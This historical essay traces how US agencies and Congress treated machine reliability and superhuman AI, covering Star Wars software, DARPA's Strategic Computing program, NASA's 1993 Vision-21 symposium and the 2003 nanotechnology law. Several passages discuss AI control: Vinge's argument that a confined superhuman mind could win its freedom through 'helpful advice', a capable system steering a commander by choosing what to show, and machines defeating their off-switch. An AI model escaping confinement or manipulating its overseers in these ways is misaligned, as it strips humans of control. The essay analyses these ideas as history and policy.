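2. Programmers find such mistakes by using the system repeatedly in real conditions. The army could do this with a robot tank, but only a nuclear attack would fully test a defense against one.
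3. The system would have to respond within minutes, which leaves people little time to notice an error and correct it.

If testing left one mistake in every 10,000 lines, a program of ten million lines would still contain 1,000 mistakes. Running three copies and using the majority result, as NASA's Saturn V computer did with its circuits, would not help if all three copies contained the same mistake.

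Real failures made the argument more persuasive. In 1979 an operator loaded a tape of a simulated Soviet attack into the computers of the North American air defense command, which set off its alarms. People discovered the error in time. Borning (1987) pointed out that nuclear forces relied heavily on computers to guide missiles, control communications and warn of attack. Some critics also feared a policy of launching missiles on warning alone. The most discussed version would give the president only a yes-or-no choice, according to Science for the People's *'Launch On Warning'*.

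#### DARPA's case

DARPA's plan, published before most of this criticism, started from the same weakness. It described a radar that was supposed to track aircraft through any maneuver. When enemy planes flying in groups of four suddenly split up in different directions, the radar pointed at the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. Engineers back home needed several days to write and deliver a solution.

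DARPA concluded that the military needed more intelligent computers. An expert system could explain its reasoning, and its users could quickly change its rules when the enemy changed tactics. Expert systems were a reasonable answer to the radar problem, where engineers already understood what had gone wrong, but they did not help with mistakes nobody had yet noticed.

More capable software would also have been harder to test. DARPA estimated that the carrier's battle management system would need 20,000 rules, which gives about 200 million pairs that might interact badly, not counting groups of three or more.

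Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the Mitre Corporation, served on a Defense Science Board panel that reported in December 1984. According to Roland, both doubted that AI was as ready as DARPA claimed, and Brooks feared that the program would waste a generation of bright young scientists. The panel endorsed the program anyway. CPSR's opposition improved the program's reputation in the Pentagon, because military officers saw the same war machines in it that CPSR did and liked the idea.

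#### What Congress did

Congress had approved Strategic Computing before Parnas resigned, and the reliability argument did not stop the program. But the defense authorization act of December 1987 limited automated missile defense by barring federal agencies from developing command systems that could fire on missiles early in their flight without an "affirmative human decision".

This counts as a duty written into law on the scale of engagement. The rule applied to one kind of weapon and was meant to keep people responsible for decisions to fire, so even a machine far less intelligent than a person could have broken it.

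### Unreliable machines and very capable ones

Parnas and CPSR feared software that would fail to do what its designers wanted, while NASA's lunar factory team had feared a machine that worked so well that its operators could no longer stop it. Proof that the Star Wars software contained no mistakes would have met Parnas's main objection, but it would not have answered the team's question about the off-switch.

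Requiring a human decision can protect against false alarms but may fail if the computer steers the person deciding. An officer with enough time and a second source of information can catch a false alarm, as people did in 1979. But in DARPA's battle management system, the computer would generate the options, simulate the results and explain which looked best. If such a system were highly capable and had goals of its own, it could steer the commander's decision by choosing what to show, so leaving the decision to the commander would no longer guarantee control.

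Finding and removing mistakes makes an unreliable machine safer, but it may make a very capable machine more dangerous, because people will trust it with more and its plans are more likely to succeed.

The two dangers overlap. The radar followed its program and failed because its designers had not foreseen a tactic. The literal-minded bulldozer driver that the NASA team imagined makes a similar mistake. In both cases the instructions leave out something that matters, and a more intelligent machine would not necessarily fill the gap as people would want. Research on testing, shutdown and clear specifications could therefore have helped with both dangers.

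Critics of military AI had little reason to connect it with superintelligence. Augarten, for example, thought that software as flexible as human thought was decades away, if it was possible at all. That was a good argument against relying on such software in the 1990s, but readers who accepted it would also have been less inclined to worry about superintelligence.

### The collapse of expectations, 1987 to 1993

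The market for specialized AI computers began to collapse around 1987. DARPA had planned to buy 25 to 40 of them a year for its researchers in the first years of Strategic Computing, but ordinary workstations soon ran the same software well enough at a lower price. In 1984, Brooks had advised the Defense Department to encourage powerful small computers, which the market was already improving. Roland credits him with foreseeing a trend that the program missed.

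DARPA changed the direction of its Strategic Computing program several times. The work that followed centered on supercomputers and networks for numerical calculation, which *Computer technology*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, describes as "a far stretch from advancing machine intelligence". The article also warns against calling Strategic Computing a failure, because the program had many goals and few agreed measures of success.

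DARPA had always expected the program's budget to peak around 1990 and then fall quickly, so a decline in the early 1990s does not prove that officials had lost faith. The program's ten-year total of more than $1 billion does not suggest that they abandoned computing research. The clearer change was in what officials wanted the money to produce. By 1993 the original Japanese project and Alvey had also ended.

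According to the usual account, researchers responded by avoiding the term "artificial intelligence" and promising less. This is plausible, since DARPA's plan had given them dated targets, such as a system that could recognize sentences from a 10,000-word vocabulary by 1992, and a sponsor could easily see whether they had met them. The best test would be to compare funding proposals from before and after 1987, but no known study does this systematically.

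Documents from before the collapse show that the silence about superintelligence had already begun. Minsky and Papert left the subject out of their 1970 and 1973 proposals to ARPA, and DARPA left it out of the chapters of its 1983 plan, when enthusiasm and budgets were both rising. At almost the same time, Gevarter, writing for NASA, cited predictions of superhuman machines as an example of the field's past embarrassments. The disappointments after 1987 may have made researchers more cautious, but those who wanted government money already had reason to avoid the subject. DARPA's wider caution about AI had ended by the early 2000s, when it was again openly funding "cognitive" systems.

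## NASA's Vision-21 symposium, 1993

In March 1993, when many AI researchers were promising less than they once had, two guest speakers at a NASA symposium in Ohio spoke openly about machines that would surpass people. They were Vernor Vinge, who presented *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. As conference speakers, they had less reason for caution than researchers writing grant proposals.

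### The Vision-21 group

Vision-21 was a volunteer group of scientists and engineers at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, where much of the work was on propulsion and power. In NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), the proceedings of the symposium, Lewis engineer Marc Millis explains the group's purpose with an S-shaped curve. Effort on a new technology brings little progress at first, then rapid gains, then smaller ones as the technology nears its physical limits. Steamships overtook sailing ships, for example, but their invention did not come from expertise in sails. Millis thought that established institutions became too good at one technology to look for the next. The group therefore gave Lewis staff a place to discuss ideas that were not ready for a formal proposal.

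Geoffrey Landis, who worked at Lewis for the contractor Sverdrup Technology and chaired the technical side of the symposium, had a related complaint. He wrote that researchers were under pressure to put something on the market within three years or face cancellation.

The group had held a symposium on space travel in the next millennium in April 1990. Sercel's paper there, *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids* (1990), speculated about mining and energy production in the late 21st century. The second meeting took place on March 30 and 31, 1993, at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio. Lewis's Aerospace Technology Directorate and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored it. The meeting's stated purpose was to encourage thinking across disciplines about the science and technology needed to explore and develop space "over the next thousand years".

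In the call for papers, *Vision 21 Symposium* (Chen, 1992), the organizers requested ideas for applying cyberspace and virtual reality to space propulsion, power and communication. Neither this call nor an earlier version, *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium* (Schilling, 1992), mentions artificial intelligence or superhuman machines. The speakers seem to have introduced the subject.

The organizers invited Vinge because they wanted keynote speakers who had each made major contributions in two fields. Vinge's fields were mathematics and science fiction, and both announcements listed him as the author of *True Names* and *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Moravec had worked on both robots and tethers for moving spacecraft between orbits. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center combined remote-controlled robots with the study of Mars, and Myron Krueger, a founder of virtual reality, combined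 technology with art.

The attendee list has about 75 names. Nearly half worked for Lewis, and another 11 worked for contractors, mostly based there. One person listed an address at NASA headquarters, and nobody listed one at DARPA or the National Science Foundation. The list omits the banquet speaker, but it suggests a local meeting with invited guests. The contributed papers ranged from a rocket engine simulator to a plan for colonizing the Milky Way.

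### Vinge's four routes

Vinge opened with a prediction that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterward. He saw four ways it could happen:

- Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, along with its users, could "wake up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers could become so close that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent.
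- Biologists could find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three routes to superhuman intelligence depend largely on better hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. Vinge based his forecast mainly on that trend. For three decades, enthusiasts had predicted thinking machines within thirty years, so he gave fixed dates, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

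Vinge expected events to move quickly, by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests solutions in the world over many generations, while people can test them in their heads, often thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people as far behind as people had left other animals.

Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. In August 1992 the computer company Thinking Machines had held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and the participants disagreed about how much computing the brain does. Some thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most agreed with Moravec's estimate that computers would catch up in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most scientists believed, in which case computers might be short of the brain's power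 by a factor of ten billion.

These differences greatly affect the forecast. At the symposium, Moravec estimated the long-run improvement in calculating machines at a thousandfold every 20 years. At that rate, closing a gap of 1,000 takes 20 years, which fits Vinge's window, but closing a gap of ten billion takes about 67 years, which is too long. Vinge thought that if the gap were that large, hardware might stop improving well before it closed, because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex design work, and that very powerful computers would then never become superhumanly intelligent.

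Vernor Vinge did not think governments could prevent the singularity if it was technically possible. He argued that the economic or military advantage of every advance in automation is so large that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

### Why he doubted confinement and built-in rules

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology, had argued that people could use superhuman machines safely by confining them or building rules into them. Vinge disagreed that either method would make the machines safe.

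Vinge called confining a superhuman machine "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house, with little access to outside data, by captors who think a million times more slowly. He argued that over a period of years, as the prisoner experiences time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom. At that ratio, the prisoner has nearly two years to think for every minute that passes for the captors.

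The captors in this example partly control the machine's speed because they own the computer. They could run it slowly, pause it between answers, or accept only answers they could check. But the machine would then be less useful, and a rival who took fewer precautions would get more from its own machine. The example also involves only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind like ours that runs faster. He thought strong superhumanity would differ in kind. A dog's mind running at very high speed, he suggested, might not reach a single human insight in a thousand years. By the same comparison, people might be unable to recognize a strongly superhuman machine's plan even if they had plenty of time to study it.

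Vinge's objection to rules was also about competition. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe, such as Asimov's laws, would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so people would prefer to build the more dangerous kind. NASA's 1980 summer study had warned instead that a machine might rewrite its own rules, but Vinge's argument applies even if the rules hold perfectly. The NASA study is not among the thirty sources he lists.

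The argument about rules depends on safety significantly reducing performance, which Vinge asserted without giving an example. A safe machine might be worth more to a buyer, as a reliable aircraft is. The argument also fails if the same rules apply to every competitor, but Vinge had already argued that laws would not work.

Vinge had little to suggest about controlling a superintelligent machine, but he thought people could influence how the process began. He wrote that small things trigger even the largest avalanche, though it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

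### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge was more constructive about the third route, which he called intelligence amplification. He thought it would probably be easier than building an artificial mind, because human evolution had already solved the hardest problems. He added that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get the top score on any written intelligence test.

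The idea resembles Licklider's partnership of people and computers, and Vinge used the word "symbiosis" for work in computer art. But Licklider wanted to use the partnership before machines surpassed people, while Vinge thought such a partnership might produce something superhuman.

Most of his proposals were for projects that an ordinary computer science department could have started in 1993:

- Let teams of a person and a computer enter chess tournaments, to encourage research on how the two can play better together than either does alone.
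- Build decision aids in which the user guides the program as much as the program advises the user.
- Design software that makes a group more effective than its individual members, partly by separating their expertise from their egos.
- Develop ways to use a computer network without sitting at a desk.
- Use the Internet as a combined human and machine tool. Vinge thought this was progressing fastest and might bring on the singularity before anything else did.

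Some of Vernor Vinge's proposals were invasive. He suggested that a direct link to the brain carrying only 100 bits a second would help stroke victims, who otherwise had to choose words from menus. He also proposed giving animal embryos access to simulated nerve structures, since a brain might make better use of a connection present as it grew.

Vinge had hoped to find that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer than building AI, but he concluded only that it might give people more options. One of his reviewers had pointed out that it could create a sinister elite. Vinge also argued that because people evolved to treat competition as deadly, a machine built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced person whose mind started from "fang and talon".

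Vinge saw a further difficulty even if everything went well. He thought a mind that lived for thousands of years without growing would end up repeating itself like a tape loop, while one that did grow might eventually have little in common with the person it had once been. Minds that could copy and merge parts of themselves would also undermine the idea of a separate self. He concluded that the new era would be too different to judge as simply good or evil.

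Vinge's essay lists projects on interfaces and networks that an agency could have funded. It does not propose research on keeping superhuman machines under control, and Vinge said he did not want AI research to receive less money.

### Moravec's successors

Moravec gave a talk called "The Universal Robot" and led a workshop called "Pigs in Cyberspace". In the talk he compared the future of robots with the evolution of animals:

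| Period | What the robots can do | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Follow programs for housework and factory work | Reptile |
| 2010–2020 | Learn from signals that act like pain and pleasure | Small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Rehearse a task in a simulated world before doing it | Monkey |
| 2030–2040 | Reason about what they perceive | Human |
| After 2050 | Replace people in every essential task | None given |

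Moravec based the timetable on an estimate of the brain's computing power. The nerve cells of the retina detect edges and motion, as computer vision programs do. He calculated that matching a human retina would take a billion computations a second, about the speed of a leading supercomputer. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion.

He thought an average computer of the time was a million times less capable than people at perception and movement. If computers improved a thousandfold every 20 years, closing that gap would take 40 years, until about 2033. Like Vinge's forecast, this date is for the hardware, and the programs could take longer.

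Moravec expected robots to start out as literal-minded slaves and slowly develop "a volition and purposes of their own". Vinge's subtitle was about how to survive, but Moravec thought people would have produced a worthy successor, the children of their minds. He expected machines to run companies and do research, then spread into space and subsidize Earth as a nature preserve.

Moravec suggested that people who did not want to stay behind could join the machines. He described a robot surgeon that replaces a conscious patient's brain with a computer simulation, one thin layer at a time, while the patient checks that each simulated layer behaves like the original.

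The workshop paper makes this escape look less attractive. In its scenario, machines have turned much of the universe into computing equipment and earn their living by trading discoveries for memory and computing time. A human mind with a simulated body would be like someone in a heavy diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To compete, it would replace its human parts with more efficient programs until nothing human remained.

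The two papers are also hard to reconcile on what the machines would want. In the talk, they learn human skills and adopt human goals and values. In the workshop paper, competition decides which machines grow and which disappear, so those that devoted many resources to people would presumably be outcompeted by those that did not. Whether the machines would maintain the nature preserve depends on which account is right.

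### How the audience responded

The notes of Vinge's discussion session are two paragraphs long. In the first, the artist Rob Fisher described using computers to design sculpture, as an example of the human-machine partnership Vinge had recommended. In the second, participants discussed access to the Internet and whether the public would fall behind universities, government and industry. Vinge and a Lewis employee, Peter Michaels, pointed out that public access was growing and cited a free network in Cleveland.

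The notes are brief and cover the part of the essay closest to work already under way. They do not mention confinement, built-in rules or human extinction, though the conversation may have gone further.

Moravec's workshop discussed what would happen to humanity if people created something more intelligent and capable than themselves. Millis, who took the notes, recorded this as the "big question". He asked whether people would survive, perhaps as "mere pets or mere livestock".

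Much of the debate was about Moravec's assumption that the machines would compete as animals do. Some participants doubted that practically immortal beings would keep a survival instinct. Others wondered whether a collective of machines would bog down like a bureaucracy, or become harmless because its members were addicted to pleasures they gave themselves. They also asked whether murder would mean the same thing if victims had backup copies. According to the notes, participants discussed what the machines would be like, but no one proposed a way to influence them.

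#### The panel

Landis also moderated a panel with the four keynote speakers, and the proceedings include a transcript. Moravec predicted that companies would automate until they had no human workers or managers. Their taxes would support people, who would be retired and "out of the game". Nobody asked why the companies would keep paying taxes once they no longer needed anything from people. Krueger objected that computers have no drive to reproduce, so they would cooperate unless someone programmed them to compete. Vinge replied that whoever built the first successful robots would probably have a reason to do so.

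Landis asked how an intelligent being could design something more intelligent than itself, the step that Good's intelligence explosion requires. Vinge thought "design" was too strong a word. He said that programmers of the largest systems already let their tools generate partial solutions, tried them out and kept whatever worked. They could make an intelligent machine this way without understanding the result, just as parents do not fully understand their children. Moravec added that the best computer vision programs had gone from having a few settings that people adjusted by hand to having several thousand that another program adjusted.

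This answer makes the explosion more plausible, but it also makes built-in rules harder to verify. Makers who do not understand how a machine works will have trouble telling whether it has adopted a rule or only behaves as if it had.

Later, Landis asked how to overcome barriers to new technology and get "to where we want to be". Krueger wanted small grants for junior researchers and complained that the National Science Foundation had been the last to take up virtual reality. Moravec said that DARPA's old practice of funding people instead of projects had seemed to work. Stoker then questioned the goal, asking whether it was "where we want to be" if people were going to build machines that would put them out of business in 50 years.

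Stoker was the only NASA employee on the panel. She was developing telepresence, in which a person sees through a distant robot's cameras and controls its movements. She described it as an alternative to AI because it used human intelligence. In Antarctica in 1992, her team operated an underwater vehicle whose camera turned with the head movements of an operator in California.

Krueger said that people would always invent new tasks for themselves, and that there was a competition "to get to this place you don't want to go". Stoker said they were heading for a collision. Krueger pointed out that people had already accepted that oxen were stronger and calculators were better at arithmetic, without much harm. Moravec thought people could live off robots as hunter-gatherers had once lived off the land. Stoker asked what would happen when machines were better at everything, and Moravec replied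 that the machines would become part of the landscape.

Krueger's examples do not fully answer her point. People kept control of the ox and the calculator because they were still better at planning, but the machines under discussion would surpass them at planning, among other things. Landis then closed by asking each panelist which technology they would most like to have. The answers were cheap transport to orbit, teleportation, time travel and a way to speed up time.

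### What NASA took up

The symposium's propulsion workshop ended with suggested next steps, and its training workshop ended with recommendations. The notes of Vinge's and Moravec's sessions contain neither. There is no known record of NASA assigning anyone to study either man's predictions afterward.

One program grew out of Vision-21. In 1996 NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center was preparing a 25-year propulsion plan, with instructions to make it more visionary than earlier ones, and it asked Lewis for the most distant ideas. According to *NASA Breakthrough Propulsion Physics Program* (Millis, 1998), Lewis used what it had learned from Vision-21 to set up a program on engines that need no propellant and on travel at or beyond the speed of light.

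Millis wanted to divide these remote goals into small steps. A project would last one to three years and cost $50,000 to $150,000. It would score higher if an experiment could test its central claim, and reviewers would count a negative result as progress. The program cost $1.6 million between 1995 and 2002, according to Centauri Dreams' *Marc Millis on Hyperspace Propulsion* (2006), and NASA deferred its funding in 2003. In *Assessing Potential Propulsion Breakthroughs*, Millis (2005) reported that of 14 research tasks, six had ruled something out, four remained unresolved and four had opened further work.

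Faster-than-light travel is at least as speculative as superintelligence, so NASA could evidently support a speculative idea if it served the agency's purposes. The method would also have suited research on controlling machines. For example, the 1980 team's question about the simplest machine that could defeat its own off-switch would have divided well into small, testable projects. But propulsion was part of NASA's assigned task, Millis was already working on it at Lewis, and Marshall had a plan to complete, while superintelligence had only visiting speakers.

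### NASA's name on the essay

NASA engaged with Vinge's idea at the lowest level of the scale, by hosting a talk. It did slightly more than provide a venue, since the organizers chose him as a keynote speaker, NASA published his essay, and a contract covered work on the proceedings. NASA published the proceedings as a "Conference Publication", which the front matter of Millis's 2005 report defines as collected papers from meetings that NASA sponsors or cosponsors. This classification does not mean that NASA judged the papers correct. In their opening remarks, Millis and Landis presented computers as new tools for scientists and did not discuss machines that surpass people.

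NASA's name nevertheless spread widely with the essay. Vinge let anyone copy or translate the whole text as long as they kept his notice, and the heading of his online version names the symposium and its sponsors. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a copy on a Carnegie Mellon website, has a similar credit, as does *Singularita* (Vinge, 1993), a Czech translation from 1998. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* also names the NASA center as the symposium's sponsor. The credit is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily conclude that NASA had sponsored the prediction as well as the symposium.

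It is harder to tell how much this contributed to the essay's influence. Vinge had already written about the singularity in his 1983 *Omni* piece and his 1986 novel, *Marooned in Realtime*. A guest editor of the magazine *Whole Earth Review*, who had been thinking about the idea since reading the novel, invited him to write about it, for reasons unrelated to NASA. According to the editor's introduction in *Technological Singularity*, Vinge replied that he had just presented a paper on the subject at the symposium, and he revised it for the magazine.

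## Superhuman AI enters a nanotechnology law, 2000 to 2008

In December 2003, ten years after Vinge's talk in Ohio, a federal law on nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules, mentioned superhuman AI. Congress set up a nanotechnology program and required it to consider the ethical and social effects of this work, including its use "in developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Congress also ordered a National Research Council study whose topics included AI, but its committee declined to assess that topic.

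### Why AI came up in a debate about nanotechnology

The US government started the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate research that its agencies funded separately. Most of the work was on materials, electronics and medicine.

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an article in *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make people an endangered species, and that researchers should give up the most dangerous work. He worried about tiny machines that copied themselves out of control and robots that would outthink their makers. In November 2002 Michael Crichton's novel *Prey*, about intelligent, self-replicating robots too small to see, brought similar fears to a wider public.

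Some officials connected the same technologies for more hopeful reasons. In December 2001 the National Science Foundation and the Commerce Department sponsored a workshop on "converging technologies", their term for combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Mihail Roco and William Bainbridge of the foundation edited the workshop's report, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (2002). It envisioned fast, direct connections between brains and machines in about 20 years, similar to what Vinge had called intelligence amplification. It also predicted that robots and software agents would become more useful because they would work on principles compatible with human goals, a compatibility that NASA's lunar factory team had treated as an unsolved problem.

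Joy's article reached Congress when the House Science Committee considered a bill to give the nanotechnology initiative a permanent legal basis. The committee held a hearing on April 9, 2003, recorded in *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (House Committee on Science, 2003). The briefing paper summarized Joy's argument and Crichton's plot, and said that many experts thought Joy's predictions belonged in science fiction. The committee's questions to its four witnesses did not mention AI.

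The four witnesses were the chemist Vicki Colvin, the political theorist Langdon Winner, Christine Peterson of the Foresight Institute, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Colvin studied how nanomaterials behave in the body and the environment, and Peterson's institute had written safety guidelines for molecular machines. Kurzweil had built a machine that read print aloud to blind people and had written two books about intelligent machines.

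### Kurzweil's testimony

In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) based his forecast on exponential growth. He estimated that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every ten years. At that rate, a part 3,000 nanometers wide in 2003 would be about 96 nanometers wide in 2023, small enough for most definitions of nanotechnology. He therefore expected most technology to be nanotechnology by the 2020s.

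He applied similar reasoning to intelligence. He estimated that the human brain has a hundred trillion connections, each making about 200 calculations a second, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations a second per brain and roughly 10^26 for everyone alive. He expected this total to hardly change while machines improved at an accelerating rate, so he concluded that machine intelligence would "vastly exceed biological intelligence" well before 2050. Like Moravec's timetable of ten years earlier, this argument covers the hardware but not the programs.

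Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to help supply both the programs and the hardware for superhuman AI, so if he was right, a nanotechnology law was a sensible place to mention it. Billions of robots the size of blood cells would scan a living brain from the inside so that engineers could copy its methods. Some could stay there as "brain extenders", adding new connections and memory. Nanotechnology would also provide the hardware once ordinary chips reached their limits, which he expected before 2020. He claimed that a cubic inch of circuits made from carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, would be a million times more powerful than a human brain.

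He shared Joy's concern about self-replicating technologies and had helped bring them to Joy's attention. He also described Joy's worry about robots that surpass people, asking who could promise that they would "remain reliably friendly to mere humans". But he disagreed with Joy's remedy. He argued that nanotechnology was advancing through hundreds of small projects, each with its own commercial reason, so no one could stop it without stopping technology as a whole. He added that a ban would leave the expertise with terrorists and others who ignored it.

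Kurzweil preferred narrow limits, such as the Foresight Institute's guideline against artificial replicators that could copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture", in which a machine must get instructions from a secure central computer each time it copies itself. This reverses the radio cutoff in NASA's lunar factory design, because these machines stop copying when they receive no signal.

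He then explained how an opponent could defeat it:

1. Someone could alter the machines to keep the instructions and pass them on. Designers could prevent this by giving each machine too little memory to hold the full set.
2. The opponent could add more memory. Designers could respond by encrypting the instructions and making them expire.
3. The opponent could break the encryption, as people had already done with music files.

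Kurzweil concluded that any protection works only "to a certain level of sophistication", so defenders have to keep improving it. He pointed to computer viruses, which had remained only a nuisance because the defenses had kept up.

That comparison is less comforting if the opponent is a machine more intelligent than all the defenders. Kurzweil did not address this case. The safeguards in his testimony were designed for engineered diseases and self-copying devices, not for superhuman AI. He may not have thought a safeguard against it was necessary, because he expected people to merge with their machines and argued that the resulting intelligence "should still be considered human".

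He thought existing regulations could handle the nanotechnology of the next few years, and he recommended that Congress spend 3 to 5 percent of the research budget on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

### Brad Sherman's amendment

Brad Sherman, a California Democrat on the Science Committee, was the member of Congress most interested in the subject. In *Issues of the Day*, a speech to the House, Sherman (2023) dated his first remarks on "engineered intelligence" to 2000.

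When the committee revised the bill on May 1, 2003, it accepted his amendment to include the implications of "nonhuman intelligence" in research on societal concerns, according to Semiconductor Digest's *Nanotech bill picks up some passengers, moves on to full House* (2003). SpaceNews also credits him. The committee rejected his other proposal, to reserve 5 percent of the nanotechnology budget for societal research, or about $118 million of the $2.36 billion the bill authorized over three years. Some members supported him, but others disagreed with setting a fixed amount.

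The full House debated the bill on May 7. According to the Congressional Record's *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), Sherman first offered to extend his speech until the chairman's next speakers arrived. He then told the House that genetic or computer engineering might create new levels of intelligence, which might become "our protector" or "our competitor", treat people as pets, or change what it means to be human.

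Sherman compared the situation with nuclear weapons. Einstein had written to President Roosevelt about nuclear fission in 1939, and less than ten years later the world had to deal with the bomb. Sherman did not expect superhuman intelligence within the decade, but he wanted work on a response to start early because he thought it would take more than a decade.

Most other speakers talked about economic growth, medicine and laboratories in their own districts. Several cited a forecast that nanotechnology would be worth $1 trillion a year by 2015. Ralph Hall of Texas, the committee's senior Democrat, contrasted concerns that seemed "more in the realm of science fiction" with the real possibility that very small particles could damage health. He wanted research on the real risks partly because nuclear power and genetically modified food had lost public trust. Even someone who supported safety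 research could see speculation about superhuman machines as a threat to public trust in nanotechnology.

On another occasion, Sherman suggested a report on supercomputers that might exceed human intelligence in about 25 years. *Brad Sherman*, a satirical Wonkette blog post, cited this as evidence that the House Science Committee was the "goofiest" committee in Congress.

### How the wording changed

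The House passed its bill on the day of the debate. The Senate had a separate bill, *S. 189* (2003), which Ron Wyden of Oregon had introduced in January. Negotiators agreed on a combined text before the final votes, so the two houses held no formal conference. The Senate passed the combined text on November 18, the House passed it two days later, and President Bush signed it on December 3.

The main differences on AI and related subjects are clear from the House Committee on Science's report on its bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), and the final law, the U.S. Congress's *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*.

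| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Final law, December 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a societal concern | "possible development of nonhuman intelligence" | "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" |
| Changes to people | "human performance enhancement" | "enhancing human intelligence" |
| Purpose of the special study | "safe nanotechnology" | "responsible development of nanotechnology" |
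| Brain technology in the study | "human brain extenders" | "enhancement of human intelligence" |
| AI in the study | Use of nanotechnology in developing AI | The same |
| Who may develop molecular manufacturing | Included in the study | Left out |

Sherman is probably the source of the idea. Crediting him with the amendment is safer than crediting him with the law's wording, because the known records do not show who replaced his phrase with the final one.

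The final phrase comes much closer to superintelligence. A machine with the mind of a mouse would count as nonhuman intelligence, but it would not exceed human capacity. The phrase is still vague because it does not specify whether the AI must surpass people at everything or only at one task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

The origin of the special study's list of topics is easier to trace. The House version had seven items, and Kurzweil's testimony touches on all of them: self-replicating machines, their release into nature, access to molecular manufacturing, encryption, defensive technologies, "brain extenders" and AI. Some of these also come from the Foresight guidelines that he quoted, and Peterson, the institute's president, testified at the same hearing. The overlap suggests but does not prove that whoever drafted the list knew the testimony or the guidelines.

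### What Congress required

The clause on superhuman AI is an example within a longer instruction. Congress told the nanotechnology program to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered", and specified how:

- Set up a research program to identify the concerns, and publish the results widely.
- Make the new nanotechnology research centers include work on them.
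- Combine this work with the technical research as far as possible.
- Hold regular public discussions, such as citizens' panels.

An agency could do all of this without hiring anyone to study superhuman AI. Congress did not require the program to show that such machines would be safe, or to slow their development.

The law authorized about $3.7 billion for five agencies over fiscal years 2005 to 2008. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in separate laws. The law divided the authorizations by agency and included none specifically for societal concerns. The program had to report its spending on the concerns in the clause each year, but only as a total, so readers could not tell whether any of the money had gone to work on AI.

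The program's history showed that a topic could appear on an official list and still receive no funding. According to an Academy review that the House committee quoted in its briefing paper, the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on the societal implications of nanotechnology in 2001, but received few and funded none. Social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers in a call written for the latter, with societal research as one of six optional extras. No social scientists sat on the committees that judged the proposals. The foundation had begun to fix this by 2003, but superhuman AI was even less familiar to the same reviewers than societal research.

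On the scale of engagement, the clause counts as a duty written into law, though a light one, since an agency could satisfy it by considering the matter.

### The National Research Council sets AI aside

In a more specific provision, Congress told the National Research Council to assess the need for "standards, guidelines, or strategies" for responsible nanotechnology, and listed the technology's use in developing AI among six topics. The assessment was part of the Council's first review of the whole initiative, due by June 10, 2005, according to the United States Code's *Nanotechnology Research and Development* (2018). The Council's *Statement of Task* repeats all six topics, so the committee doing the review knew that AI was among them.

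The National Research Council published the review as *A Matter of Size* (2006). In the preface, the committee gave AI as its example of "the more futuristic aspects of nanotechnology" and said that assessing whether such topics needed standards and guidelines would be "premature and speculative at best". It compared them to topics popular in science fiction and chose to address "potential real risks rather than perceived risks".

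The chapter on responsible development therefore dealt with health and the environment. It reported that scientists had published about 100 times as much on the toxicity of incidental fine particles, such as soot, as on that of engineered nanomaterials. It described two experiments in which carbon nanotubes put into the lungs of mice and rats had toxic effects unlike those of ordinary carbon particles. It called for much more of this research, especially to protect people who made the materials.

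#### Was the committee right?

Congress had given the committee 13 tasks for the general review, in addition to the two special studies, and the committee decided to cover only topics for which it could find some reliable data. A scientist in 2006 could put nanotubes into a rat's lungs, but nobody could test a superhuman machine. Congress had asked whether standards or strategies were necessary, and "not yet" was a possible answer.

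However, Congress had included AI by name, and the preface contains little argument for leaving it out. The committee defined responsible development as including "every reasonable effort to anticipate and mitigate adverse implications", and it is hard to anticipate implications if evidence of them has to exist first. The committee responded to scarce data on nanotubes by recommending more research, but it dropped AI when data on that subject were also scarce.

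The topic was also less futuristic than the committee assumed. The study was supposed to cover only "the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence", and the clause about exceeding human capacity is in another part of the law. Kurzweil had pointed out in 2003 that the parts of ordinary computer chips were already small enough to count as nanotechnology. Faster chips made it possible to run larger AI programs, and the committee could have assessed what this trend meant for AI over the next ten years without taking a position on superintelligence.

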